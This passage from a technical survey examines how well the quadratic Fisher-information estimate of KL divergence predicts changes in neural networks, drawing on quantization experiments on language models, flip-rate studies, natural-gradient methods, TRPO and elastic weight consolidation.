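Some methods store a simplified F instead of multiplying by the full one. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, uses the diagonal form, which keeps only the terms F_ii δᵢ². This form underestimates δᵀFδ whenever the omitted terms F_ij δᵢδⱼ add up to a positive number, which happens when several weight changes push the predictions the same way. In model B at (2, 1), the diagonal entries are 1 and 4. For a unit step, the diagonal form gives 3.4 instead of the true value of 5 in the worst direction, (1, 2)/√5, and 1.6 instead of zero in the harmless direction, (2, −1)/√5.

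The shortfall can be much larger. If the predicted mean is the sum of n weights, every entry of F is 1, so the diagonal form is n times too small for an equal change to all the weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the factor can't exceed n, but n can be the number of parameters. For independent errors with mean zero, the omitted terms cancel on average, so the diagonal form is right on average.

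Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Dangel and colleagues explain in detail, keeps some of the correlations within each layer. In a linear layer, the score for the weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input a and the gradient g of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. Each entry in the layer's block of F is an average of products of two entries of a and two entries of g. K-FAC averages aaᵀ and ggᵀ separately and takes the Kronecker product of the results. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two averages have 34 million in total. The largest eigenvalue of the approximate block is the product of the largest eigenvalues of the two averages.

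K-FAC can also underestimate. Suppose a and g are single numbers, both equal to 1 on the same 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The true entry is 0.01, but K-FAC's product of averages is 0.0001. K-FAC would overestimate if large inputs tended to coincide with small gradients. *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity* proposes an algorithm that captures off-diagonal terms without building the full matrix, and criticises diagonal methods for discarding these terms.

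The common layer-by-layer version of K-FAC leaves out the blocks of F that link different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this omission on the Hessian H by multiplying it by random vectors with and without those blocks. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the average relative error was 0.94 and the cosine similarity was 0.31. For a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the error was 1.21 and the cosine similarity was close to zero. The links between layers are therefore large, but this is a harsh test of the quadratic form vᵀHv, because the terms linking layers average to zero for a random v. Leaving them out would do most damage in directions that coordinate several layers, such as a top eigenvector. The sum of the largest eigenvalues of the exact blocks of F, one per layer, is a safe alternative because λ_max of F never exceeds it.

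Sun studies a simplification that replaces diag(p) − ppᵀ with diag(p). This ignores that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, so it can never underestimate the quadratic form. For a DistilBERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the resulting diagonal entries were too large by a factor of several hundred on average.

### Spectra of neural networks

The Fisher information matrix of a neural network typically has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, derived this for networks with random weights and Gaussian outputs. As the width M of the layers grows, the average eigenvalue shrinks like 1/M while the largest grows like M. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) adds that the number of large eigenvalues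 equals the number of network outputs.

The trace is the average eigenvalue, which shrinks like 1/M, times the number of parameters, which grows like M². The trace therefore grows like M, as λ_max does. In these random networks, the trace overestimates λ_max by a factor that depends on the number of outputs but hardly on the width.

Meterez and colleagues measured the spectrum of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals F for softmax outputs, in trained language models with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. For models trained with batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum had a head with roughly one eigenvalue per vocabulary token, mostly in the layer that computes the logits. Beyond the head, the i-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as 1/i, and the corresponding eigenvectors were spread across all types of layer. The spectrum changed little over the second half of training. These matrices include a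 separate scale factor for each type of layer, taken from the learning rates, so their λ_max does not refer to plain Euclidean changes in the weights.

The eigenvalues also depend on which inputs are sampled. Sun found that 58% of the Fisher matrix's diagonal entries for RoBERTa's token embeddings were exactly zero, because the corresponding tokens did not occur in the sample. Changing these embedding weights could still have a large effect on the model's predictions for text that contains the missing tokens.

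### Typical and worst directions

The skewed spectrum makes λ_max a poor guide to the effect of most parameter changes. Let v be a random unit vector in a space of P parameters. Its entries average zero in pairs, and each has an average square of 1/P. Hence

E[vᵀFv] = trace(F)/P,

which is the average eigenvalue.

If the i-th largest eigenvalue of a model with 150 million parameters is λ_max/i, the eigenvalues sum to about 19 λ_max and their average is λ_max divided by 7.7 million. In the earlier worked example with λ_max = 100 and r = 0.01, a change in a random direction would then give a quadratic estimate of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats instead of 0.005, and a TV limit of 0.00002 instead of 0.05. The quadratic estimate would vary little between random directions, with a standard deviation of about 9% of its average.

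A random change would have to be about 2,800 times longer than the worst one to produce the same estimate, and the quadratic estimate may no longer hold at that length. Real changes are also not all random. Meterez and colleagues found that the squared components of the training-loss gradient along the eigenvectors fell roughly as i^(−1.1), only slightly faster than the eigenvalues, in the part of the spectrum they could resolve. If both patterns held for the whole spectrum, vᵀFv for a step along the gradient would be about 17% of λ_max, over a million times the value for a random direction. The λ_max bound would then be loose for random noise but fairly close for a step of plain gradient descent.

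### How rounding the weights shifts λ_max

Rounding the parameters changes F. Alekberli and Karimov (2026) study the effect on its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, in *Spectral Perturbation of the Empirical Fisher Information Matrix under Weight Quantization*. They use Weyl's inequality, which limits how far adding one symmetric matrix to another can move the eigenvalues. According to their main theorem, quantization noise does not lower λ_max, apart from a third-order remainder, and raises it under a mild condition. They want to monitor deployed language models by dividing the current λ_max by a baseline value and raising an alarm when the ratio passes a threshold.

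For a model with 4-bit weights, Alekberli and Karimov needed an alarm threshold about 244 times larger than a preliminary estimate at full precision. They stress that they measured this ratio once and did not derive it, and they leave predicting its size as an open problem. Because the ratio compares alarm thresholds, it does not show that rounding multiplies λ_max by 244 in general. They also report that measurements on twelve models, with 1,080 trajectories in total, broadly agree with their predictions.

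Their results concern the empirical Fisher, and the Fisher matrix can behave differently. When half of model A's labels are yes and half are no, the empirical Fisher is (p² + (1 − p)²)/2. At θ = 0, where p = 0.5, this is at its minimum of 0.25, so any rounding error in θ raises it. The Fisher information p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25 there, so the same error lowers it. In model B, λ_max is a² + b², so rounding a from 2 to 1.9 at b = 1 lowers it from 5 to 4.61. Rounding errors that average zero would raise λ_max on average, by the sum of their variances. A bound for a rounded model therefore needs λ_max computed at the rounded weights, or along the whole path to them.

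## How well does the quadratic estimate predict changes in real language models?

Rounding a language model's weights, known as quantization, is a convenient way to test the estimate ½ δᵀFδ. Developers usually release models with 16 bits per weight, and people round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to run the models in less memory. The rounding errors are a known parameter change, so researchers can compute the estimate and compare it with the measured KL divergence. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the two agreed to within about 15% for most of the rounded models. In a few cases the estimate was 4 to 383 times too low, though the quadratic approximation was not always the cause.

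### Rounding errors in Qwen3-8B

Lu and Ni, in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch*, asked whether the estimate could replace the slow quality tests used to choose a number format. They rounded the weights of five open models to three formats. In int8, each weight becomes one of up to 256 whole numbers times a scale, and each channel of a weight matrix has its own scale. Int4 allows only 16 whole numbers, with one scale for every 128 weights. Fp8 is an 8-bit floating-point format with one scale per matrix.

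Lu and Ni had the original model generate 256-token continuations of several hundred prompts, then measured the KL divergence from the original to the rounded model on those texts. To predict it, they took the gradient g of each continuation's log probability and computed ½ Σᵢ gᵢ²Δᵢ², where Δ is the rounding error. This is the diagonal form of the estimate, with outputs drawn from the model as the definition of F requires. It needs one backward pass per continuation, and then each additional format requires only a sum.

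One test of whether the divergence grows quadratically with rounding error scaled that error by a factor α between 1/8 and 1. On Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the ratio of measured divergence to the estimate changed by at most 5% while α² grew 64-fold. After calibration on int4 with groups of 128 weights, the estimate also predicted the divergence for groups of 32, 64 and 256 to within 4%. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the error average zero, raised the divergence 2.25-fold, compared with a predicted 2.28-fold.

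The absolute size of the divergence was harder to predict. For the same model and the same rounding, the measured divergence was about 0.86, 0.68 and 0.57 times the estimate on three sets of texts. This is because a few continuations have very large gradients, and squaring gives them a disproportionate share of the average. The top 5% of continuations supplied up to 24% of the prediction. When Lu and Ni dropped the largest 5% of both the measured and the predicted values, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence was between 0.95 and 1.08 in all 18 combinations of text set, format and gradient precision.

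They chose this trimming after seeing the Qwen3-8B results, so they tested it on other models with a pass mark fixed in advance:

| Model | int8 | fp8 | int4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.09 |

Each entry is the measured divergence divided by the diagonal estimate, after trimming. Eight of the twelve are within 15% of 1, and the other four fall outside that range for three reasons. Trimming is better suited to comparing formats on typical text than to bounding the average, because it discards the texts where the predictions change most.

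### A fourth-order term in OLMo-2

Terms beyond the second order or an error in the estimate of F could explain why the quadratic estimate was too low for int4 on OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. A gap caused by higher-order terms would close as the scale α shrank, while one caused by an error in F would stay the same, so Lu and Ni repeated the measurement at smaller scales. For int4, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.05 at α = 1/8, 1.11 at 1/2 and 1.35 at 1, while for int8 it stayed at about 1.01. They then fitted aα² + bα³ + cα⁴ to the divergence. The second-order coefficient was 1.04 times the prediction, and the fourth-order term made up 22% of the divergence at full scale, which accounts for nearly all of the gap.

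The size of the divergence did not predict this. OLMo-2's int4 divergence was 20.6 nats per continuation, or 0.08 nats per token. Qwen3-8B's was larger, at 0.12 nats per token, yet its ratio did not depend on α.

### One matrix in Qwen3-32B

On Qwen3-32B, the int4 ratio fell only from 5.18 at full scale to 4.0 at quarter scale, so the error came mainly from the estimate of F. The diagonal form leaves out the products of different weights' contributions, which cancel on average only if the signs of the rounding errors are unrelated to the gradient.

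Lu and Ni also recorded the sum d = Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ over the weights in each matrix. Squaring d includes the products between different weights in the same matrix, which the diagonal estimate leaves out. The resulting block estimate, ½ Σ d² over all matrices, was 3.63 times the diagonal one. At quarter scale, the measured divergence was 0.93 times the block estimate by the plain average and 1.13 times by the trimmed average. Including products between weights in different matrices added nothing further.

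Nearly all of the difference came from the last layer's down projection matrix, which carries the feed-forward output back into the model's main stream of activations. Its block estimate was 32 times its diagonal estimate. If the signs of the errors were unrelated to the gradient, a ratio that large would occur about one time in a million. Two of the matrix's 25,600 input columns accounted for most of the excess.

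A follow-up experiment confirmed the matrix's role. Rounding only that matrix gave a divergence of 196 nats per continuation, compared with 193 for rounding the whole model and 27 for rounding everything except the matrix. Rounding the matrix's entries up or down at random, still to 4 bits, removed the alignment and cut the divergence at quarter scale by a factor of 15.

Lu and Ni could not find the cause in the weight statistics, which did not support their guess that a few outliers stretched the int4 scales and so rounded many smaller weights to zero. The alignment appears only when the rounding errors and the gradients are examined together, so detecting it requires comparing the diagonal and block estimates for each matrix. The same backward pass supplies both estimates.

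### Errors from low-precision gradients

An earlier experiment overestimated the divergence about fourfold for every format. Lu and Ni reran its code, got the same result, and traced the error to gradients computed in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only 8 significant bits. For most continuations, bf16 gave the same estimate as the 32-bit format fp32. But for three or four of the 512 continuations, the bf16 estimate was more than ten times too large, and for one it was over 1,200 times too large. Leaving out the three continuations they had flagged beforehand raised the ratio of measured to predicted divergence from 0.22–0.29 to 0.98–1.16.

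To find where the error arose, they followed the gradient backwards through the network for four of these continuations. In the last layer, the bf16 gradient was off by 2% to 13%. By the second layer from the bottom, the error was 14 to 117 times as large as the gradient. Using fp32 only for the lower half of the backward pass left 1.7% of the final error, while using it only for the upper half left 96%.

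These errors made the estimate too high, so a limit based on it would be needlessly strict rather than unsafe. The estimate had no such large errors for OLMo-2.

Numerical noise produces some measured divergence even between two runs of the same model. When Lu and Ni ran one model twice in the serving software vLLM, with its sums taken in a different order, the two runs diverged by 0.17 to 0.22 nats over 768 tokens, or about 0.00025 nats per token. When they rounded a different model, Mistral-7B, to int8, the divergence was only 0.0005 nats per token, so noise of this size can be a substantial part of a measurement at 8 bits.

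### Expert switching in a mixture-of-experts model

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small weight change can switch a token to different experts, and a quadratic form cannot describe such jumps. When the weight change from int8 quantization was scaled by α, the divergence grew as α^0.63 instead of the α² expected for a smooth model. The estimate was 4.1 times too low at full scale and 27 times too low at a quarter of it, whereas in a smooth model it would improve as the change shrank.

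The share of routing choices that changed rose from 6.6% at quarter scale to 11.7% at full scale, which is slower than the linear growth in the earlier toy model of rerouting. Many of these choices must be nearly tied, since switching the arithmetic from fp32 to bf16 changed 12% of them. The estimate did much better for int4, with a ratio of 1.09 and growth of α^1.65, presumably because the larger rounding error causes enough smooth change to outweigh the effect of the routing changes.

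Lu and Ni report all this only as an observation. They had planned to compare the model with Qwen3-32B as an ordinary control, but Qwen3-32B failed its own test.

### Random noise in 15 settings

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) covers many more models, with 802 altered copies of 19 open models that have 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations include rounding, pruning (setting some weights to zero), removing whole layers and adding random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and compared predictions at every position, so a changed prediction could not affect the text that came after it.

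The copies with noise added to their weights give the cleanest test of the expansion. If every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the expected estimate is exactly ½σ² times the trace of F, whatever the off-diagonal entries are. For 126 noisy copies, across 15 combinations of model and text collection, the divergence was between 0.001 and 0.05 nats per token. For these copies, the median ratio of measured to estimated divergence was 0.986, and no copy was more than 11% off. The error stayed within 15% up to 0.25 nats, but beyond 2 nats the measured divergence was typically 1.4 times the estimate.

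The quadratic range, which extends to 0.25 nats, includes most 4-bit models. When Felicio rounded weights to the nearest value, the median divergence was 0.0009 nats per token at 8 bits, 0.108 at 4 bits and 0.34 at 3 bits. A few 4-bit models reached 0.75 nats.

### From KL divergence to changed tokens

The flip rate, the share of positions where the most probable next token changes, is easier to interpret than a KL divergence in nats. For small changes, it should grow as the square root of the divergence. A parameter change of length r shifts the gap between the top two logits in proportion to r, so the share of positions where the shift closes the gap also grows in proportion to r, while the divergence grows as r².

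Felicio found that the flip rate grew roughly as √KL for each model on each text collection, with exponents near ½. Nine very different kinds of alteration followed the same curve to within about 5.5%. The ratio of flip rate to √KL stayed level up to about 0.25 nats and was 21% higher when KL exceeded 1 nat.

Across models and texts, though, the flip rate ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 times √KL, so a divergence of 0.01 nats per token could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of the top tokens changed. Most of this variation comes from averaging the divergence over tokens before taking the root. If every token in a text has a divergence of 0.01 nats, the average root is 0.1. If 4% of the tokens have a divergence of 0.25 nats and the rest have none, the average divergence is still 0.01, but the average root is only 0.02, so the first text would have about five times as many flips.

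Felicio measured this effect by dividing the average of √KL across tokens by the square root of the average KL. The result was 0.38 on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, and 0.75 on ordinary prose. Differences in this factor accounted for 70% of the variation in the ratio of flip rate to √KL.

Averaging does not distort total variation (TV), because it involves no square root. The flip rate was about equal to the average TV, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. No theorem guarantees this match. Felicio proves that a flip requires a TV of at least half the gap between the top two probabilities, but the resulting upper bound on flips was typically about six times the actual number.

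A case with only two competing tokens shows why the ratio of the share of flipped positions to the average TV is close to 1. Let m be the gap between the two logits, and suppose that small gaps are equally common at every size, with density ρ. If a perturbation changes each gap by c, up or down with equal probability, it flips the order of the tokens at a share ½ρc of positions. The TV at a position with gap m is c times the slope of the logistic function at m. This slope integrates to ½ over all positive m, so the average TV is also ½ρc. Real distributions differ from this case in two ways that roughly cancel. Small gaps are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top pair also move, which lowers it.

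In these measurements of rounded and pruned models, the limit from Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ 0.71√KL, was about twice the average TV on ordinary prose and four times the average on GSM8K. Felicio's factors give an average TV of about 0.35√KL on prose and 0.18√KL on GSM8K.

Felicio then tested predictions registered in advance. On a new collection of Python programs, the ratio of flips to TV lay between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, but the different kinds of alteration no longer fell on one curve when plotted against √KL. Among three models outside the original study, the ratio fell to 0.91 for one on code. Felicio also tested speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. TV predicted the share of tokens accepted with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%, while predictions from KL were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on maths problems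 and by about 20% on code.

None of these measures shows whether a changed token is worse than the original. Felicio compared two methods of pruning Gemma-3-4B that had the same divergence on GSM8K (0.10 nats per token) and nearly the same flip rate. One lowered the share of correct answers by 33 percentage points, and the other raised it by 5.

### Underestimates of up to 383 times

Liu, Lu and colleagues' *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports by far the largest errors in the quadratic estimate. They start from models already rounded to 4 bits, where each stored value represents an interval of weights that would round to it, called a cell. They teach a model new facts by moving its weights within their cells, so that rounding it again returns exactly the released file.

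The predicted drift from moving weights within their cells uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix F. Let mᵢ be the distance from weight i to the nearer wall of its cell, and suppose the weight moves by a random amount drawn uniformly between −ρmᵢ and ρmᵢ. The variance of this move is ρ²mᵢ²/3, so the expected estimate is (ρ²/6) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢmᵢ². On Qwen3-1.7B, the measured drift was 15.9 times this value at ρ = 1/8 and 383 times at ρ = 1. On Qwen3-4B, it was up to 278 times this value. Even the largest value the diagonal estimate can take for moves of this size was up to 128 times too low.

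The moves do not look harder to predict than the errors Lu and Ni studied. At ρ = 1 they are about as large as ordinary 4-bit rounding errors. They are also independent, so the cross terms cancel on average, unlike in the down projection of Qwen3-32B. The estimate was accurate for Felicio's random noise, which is nearly the same kind of change. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose moderately at ρ = 1, from 11.34 to 12.9. This is a rise in loss of 0.13 nats per token, well inside the range where Felicio found the estimate reliable.

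The difference therefore more likely comes from the estimator or from how damage is measured. Lu and Ni multiply the gradient for each continuation by the actual rounding errors and compare the result with the KL divergence on the same continuation. Liu and colleagues combine one stored diagonal with the cell widths, and they seem to measure drift as the rise in loss on real text. Part of that rise depends on the labels, and F does not predict that part.

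Liu and colleagues' figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. They report that the damage on Qwen3-1.7B grew as ρ^2.43, close to the predicted ρ². At that rate, the gap between drift and estimate would widen 2.4-fold from ρ = 1/8 to ρ = 1, but it widened 24-fold. They do not establish the cause. They calibrate ρ by measurement and do not use the diagonal form as a guarantee.

### Choosing how many bits each matrix gets

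The estimate can be useful even when its absolute size is uncertain, because deciding where to spend bits requires only relative sensitivities. Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025), in *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, simplify F in two steps for this purpose. They drop the off-diagonal entries, and then they replace the diagonal entries for each weight matrix t with their average f_t. This leaves a weighted sum of squared rounding errors:

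KL ≈ ½ Σ_t f_t Σ_{i in t} δᵢ².

Each additional bit halves the spacing between the available values and so cuts the squared error fourfold. With b_t bits, the error per weight is therefore proportional to R_t² · 4^(−b_t), where R_t is the root-mean-square size of the matrix's weights. For a fixed total number of bits, the sum is smallest when one more bit per weight would help every matrix equally. This means that f_t R_t² · 4^(−b_t) has to be the same for all of them, which gives

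b_t = b₀ + log₂ R_t + ½ log₂ f_t,

where the constant b₀ sets the overall size. A matrix with four times the average Fisher information of another, and weights of the same size, gets one more bit per weight.

On open language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this rule saved up to 0.25 bits per parameter at the same divergence, or about 0.25 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. It strongly improved results for 8 of 11 models, and the main exceptions were Gemma models. When Orr and colleagues tested the simplified estimate on random noise, it also broke down for Gemma.

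Lu and Ni built a similar tool from their block estimate. It starts with every layer at int4 and upgrades layers to int8 or bf16, each time choosing the upgrade that removes the most predicted divergence per added byte. It stops when 1.5 times the predicted divergence is within a set budget. They tested it on Mistral-7B, from a model family they had not used in their earlier analysis. The measured divergence was 1.03 to 1.12 times the prediction for all six configurations, and the tool met all three budgets. Computing the predictions took eight minutes on one GPU. The diagonal estimate would have done about as well on this model, since none of its matrices had errors aligned with the gradient.

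Optimising against an estimate also introduces a bias. With only 8 continuations for calibration, some layers look harmless by chance, and the tool tends to leave those at int4. Lu and Ni resampled their data and found that predictions for the chosen configurations were too low by a factor of 1.16 to 1.44 with 8 continuations, but only about 1.02 with 256.

### The volume of the low-divergence region

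Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, test whether KL divergence grows quadratically with distance from a trained network, without computing the Fisher information matrix. They move away from the network in a random direction and find the distance at which the average KL divergence from the original reaches a cutoff ε. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the volume of the region around the network where the divergence stays below ε. If the divergence is quadratic, each distance grows as √ε, so in n dimensions the volume grows as ε^(n/2).

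For the language model Pythia 31M, the volume roughly followed this power law over the cutoffs Scherlis and Belrose tried. For an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, it did so between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. They weight the volume by the distribution from which the network's initial weights were drawn, because some weights have no effect on the network's outputs on the test data and would make the unweighted volume infinite. They suspect that this weighting, or the use of KL divergence instead of the training loss, is why they don't see the slower shrinking that local learning coefficients detect near singular points.

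Their experiment measured how fast the divergence grows along random directions, so it gives little information about the size of the divergence or about special directions. Another of their results suggests that the quadratic form describes the flattest directions poorly. If the region were exactly the ellipsoid ½ δᵀFδ ≤ ε, multiplying the random directions by F^(−½) would give the exact volume from a single sample. On a network with 4,810 parameters, sampling with a close variant of this matrix did hardly better than sampling without it, whereas a version that used only the diagonal did much better. They found this surprising, and one explanation they offer is that the directions flattest at the centre are not quite the longest directions of the region. This would be expected if higher-order terms dominate where F is nearly zero.

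### Tests on activations

Like *FishBack*, two 2026 papers apply the expansion to a model's activations rather than its weights. Their results support the formula but do not show the range of weight changes over which it is accurate.

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) made small changes at three depths in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 tests, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi chose changes small enough to be local, so the tests confirm the coefficient ½ and the Fisher matrix but do not show where the estimate fails.

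*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) uses the same expansion to calculate how much noise one could add to stored activations without spoiling the predictions. Bell also tests much larger changes. Deleting the 128 most sensitive directions from the activations of Mistral-7B, halfway through the network, changed the predictions by only 0.06 nats, while keeping those directions and deleting all the others changed them by several nats. In the GPT-2 family, deleting the most sensitive directions had the larger effect. Bell treats these figures only as measurements, because deletions this large fall outside the range of the expansion.

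### The usable range

The weight tests can be compared in nats per token. For models without expert routing, the estimate was within about 15% of the measured divergence up to roughly 0.05 nats, both for Felicio's noise and for Mistral-7B in int4. Between 0.05 and 0.25 nats, the noise results stayed within 15%, but the estimate for OLMo-2 in int4, at 0.08 nats, was too low by a factor of 1.35. Qwen3-32B in int4 reached 0.75 nats, where even the block estimate was too low by a factor of 1.2 on average. Above the quadratic range, the estimate is usually too low, which is the unsafe direction.

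The quadratic estimate stays accurate well beyond the point where a model's behaviour visibly changes. At 0.25 nats, Felicio's ratios imply that between 6% and 28% of the most probable tokens differ. So for ordinary models, a change that leaves nearly all top tokens the same is usually small enough for the quadratic estimate to be accurate.

These limits come from rounding, pruning and random noise, which spread a change over many directions. None of these studies moved the weights along the top eigenvector of F, the case that the bound ½ λ_max r² describes. A step in that direction reaches a given divergence at a far shorter length, and it is untested whether the quadratic estimate stops holding at the same number of nats.

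Two checks that need little compute would have caught the failures that Lu and Ni found. Under the quadratic estimate, halving a change should cut the divergence about fourfold, but the factor was about 4.9 for OLMo-2 in int4 and about 1.5 for the mixture-of-experts model in int8. This check would have missed the fivefold error on Qwen3-32B, where the factor was about 4.5 and the estimate was too low at every scale. Comparing the diagonal and block estimates for each matrix would have exposed that error.

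## How is the estimate used to limit change during training?

Training methods can set a limit on the KL divergence and use the quadratic estimate ½ δᵀFδ to find a parameter change δ that stays within it. Reinforcement learning limits each update this way. Continual learning uses the estimate to protect earlier abilities while a model learns new ones, and some fine-tuning methods use the Fisher matrix F to choose which weights to train. Limiting the estimate steers training towards directions where F is small, and there the estimate is most likely to be far too low, so methods that rely on it need some protection against such underestimates.

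### The best step for a fixed KL budget

Suppose training should increase an objective with gradient g, and each step may use at most ε nats of KL divergence. To first order, a step δ raises the objective by gᵀδ, so the best step maximises gᵀδ subject to ½ δᵀFδ ≤ ε. This step uses the whole budget, and the gradients of the two expressions are parallel there, so g = μFδ for some number μ. Solving for δ, and choosing μ to use up the budget, gives

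δ = √(2ε / (gᵀF⁻¹g)) · F⁻¹g,

which raises the objective by √(2ε · gᵀF⁻¹g). The direction F⁻¹g is the natural gradient.

For example, let F be diagonal with entries 100 and 1, let g be (1, 1), and let the budget be 0.005 nats. If we know only that λ_max is 100, we have to limit the step's length to 0.01, and the best such step gains 0.014. The natural-gradient step is (0.001, 0.0995) and gains 0.10, about seven times as much, because it moves almost entirely in the direction that affects the predictions less.

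The same preference can make the step exceed its divergence budget. In model A at θ = −6, where yes has a probability of 0.25%, a budget of 0.01 nats gives a step of 2.85 towards yes. The true divergence is 0.032 nats, about three times the budget. If F is singular, the formula cannot be used, because F⁻¹ does not exist.

The usual fix is damping, which adds βI to F and keeps the step shorter than √(2ε/β). In *Natural Gradient Methods*, Shrestha (2023) tested natural-gradient training on small networks and describes β as difficult to choose, because a small value still allows very large steps while a large one turns the method back into ordinary gradient descent. Shrestha also found that training got much worse with small batches, which give a noisy estimate of F.

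### Trust region policy optimization

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model that assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) collects experience with the current policy and uses it to estimate how well a slightly different one would do. An action's advantage is the extra reward it brings compared with the current policy's average in that state. The estimate, called the surrogate objective, averages the advantages of the sampled actions, weighting each by the ratio of the action's new probability to its current one. It does not account for the different states a new policy would visit, so it is reliable only for small changes.

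Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove that

true reward ≥ surrogate − C · (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4Aγ/(1 − γ)²,

where A is the largest advantage in size and γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to one now. For A = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600, so a divergence of just 0.01 nats subtracts 396 from the guarantee. (Schulman and colleagues convert TV to KL with a weaker inequality than Pinsker's, which would halve C.) Steps that respect this guarantee would be tiny. They therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit ε, and the largest divergence with the average over states. On a pole-balancing task small enough to test both, limiting the largest divergence led to somewhat slower learning.

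Each TRPO update has four steps:

1. Collect experience with the current policy, and compute the gradient g of the surrogate objective.
2. Solve Fs = g approximately for a search direction s, using the conjugate gradient algorithm. This needs only products of F with vectors. After k products, it has found the s that minimises ½ sᵀFs − gᵀs among all combinations of g, Fg, …, Fᵏ⁻¹g.
3. Set the step to √(2ε/(sᵀFs)) · s. The estimated divergence of a step βs is ½β²sᵀFs, and this length makes it exactly ε.
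4. Compute the surrogate and the actual average KL divergence at the new parameters, without any Taylor approximation. Shrink the step repeatedly until the surrogate improves and the divergence is at most ε.

Schulman and colleagues found that ten conjugate-gradient iterations were enough, and that they could estimate F from 10% of the data. The ten Fisher-vector products then take about as much computation as the gradient.

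The line search in step 4 protects against errors in the quadratic estimate. In the model A example, it would reject the first step, at 0.032 nats, and accept one half as long, at 0.004 nats. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that the Taylor approximations can produce a step that violates the limit or fails to improve the surrogate. If no step passes, TRPO keeps the old policy (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Schulman and colleagues report that, without the search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

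The search cannot detect changes in states missing from the batch, and its average can hide a large change in a few states. When the estimate is too high, the search accepts a needlessly short step.

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots, with ε = 0.01 and policies of 364 to 8,206 parameters. It learned all three tasks. A natural-gradient method with a fixed multiplier μ updates the policy in the same direction, but even with its best step size it produced no forward hopping or walking. The size of each policy update therefore mattered a great deal.

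### Limits on change in language-model training

TRPO is hard to apply to language models because its constrained optimisation takes a lot of computation, according to *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026). Most reinforcement learning for language models uses clipping instead. With clipping, a sampled action stops contributing to the gradient once the ratio of its new to its old probability leaves the interval from 1 − c to 1 + c (*Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, 2026). The widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) works in a similar way.

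If the ratio stayed within this interval for every possible token, the total variation (TV) would be at most c/2 and KL(new‖old) at most c². With c = 0.2, those limits are 0.1 and 0.04 nats. But clipping does not enforce the interval, because it acts only on sampled tokens, and updates made for other tokens can still push a ratio outside. At the first update from a batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect, however large the step.

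Recent work has returned to explicit limits. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the constraint as a limit on the largest TV in any state and uses Pinsker's inequality to justify a KL limit in its place. *QUATRO* (2026) limits KL(new‖old) separately for each prompt, so one prompt cannot use up the budget of many others. For a reward R(y) on response y, the best distribution within the limit is

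new(y) ∝ old(y) · e^(R(y)/ν),

with ν chosen so that the divergence equals ε. This changes the log probability of each response by R(y)/ν, apart from a constant. The divergence is therefore about Var(R)/(2ν²) for small budgets, and the average reward rises by about √(2ε · Var(R)), the same form as the gain from a natural-gradient step. The formula describes an ideal distribution, and a network trained towards it may only come close.

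Limiting each update relative to the previous policy does not cap the total change. If 100 updates of 0.01 nats each all moved the predictions in the same direction, the quadratic estimate for the whole change would be 100² × 0.01 = 100 nats, compared with about 1 nat if the updates were unrelated. Limiting the total change requires comparing the policy with a fixed copy of the original model.

### Elastic weight consolidation

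Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the continual-learning method that Liu and Chang corrected, restrains change with a penalty in place of a hard limit. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from Bayes' rule. After tasks A and B, the log probability of the weights given the data is

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

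Everything learned from task A is in the second term. They approximate it by a Gaussian centred on the weights θ_A reached after task A, with the diagonal of F as its precision (inverse variance). Training on task B then minimises

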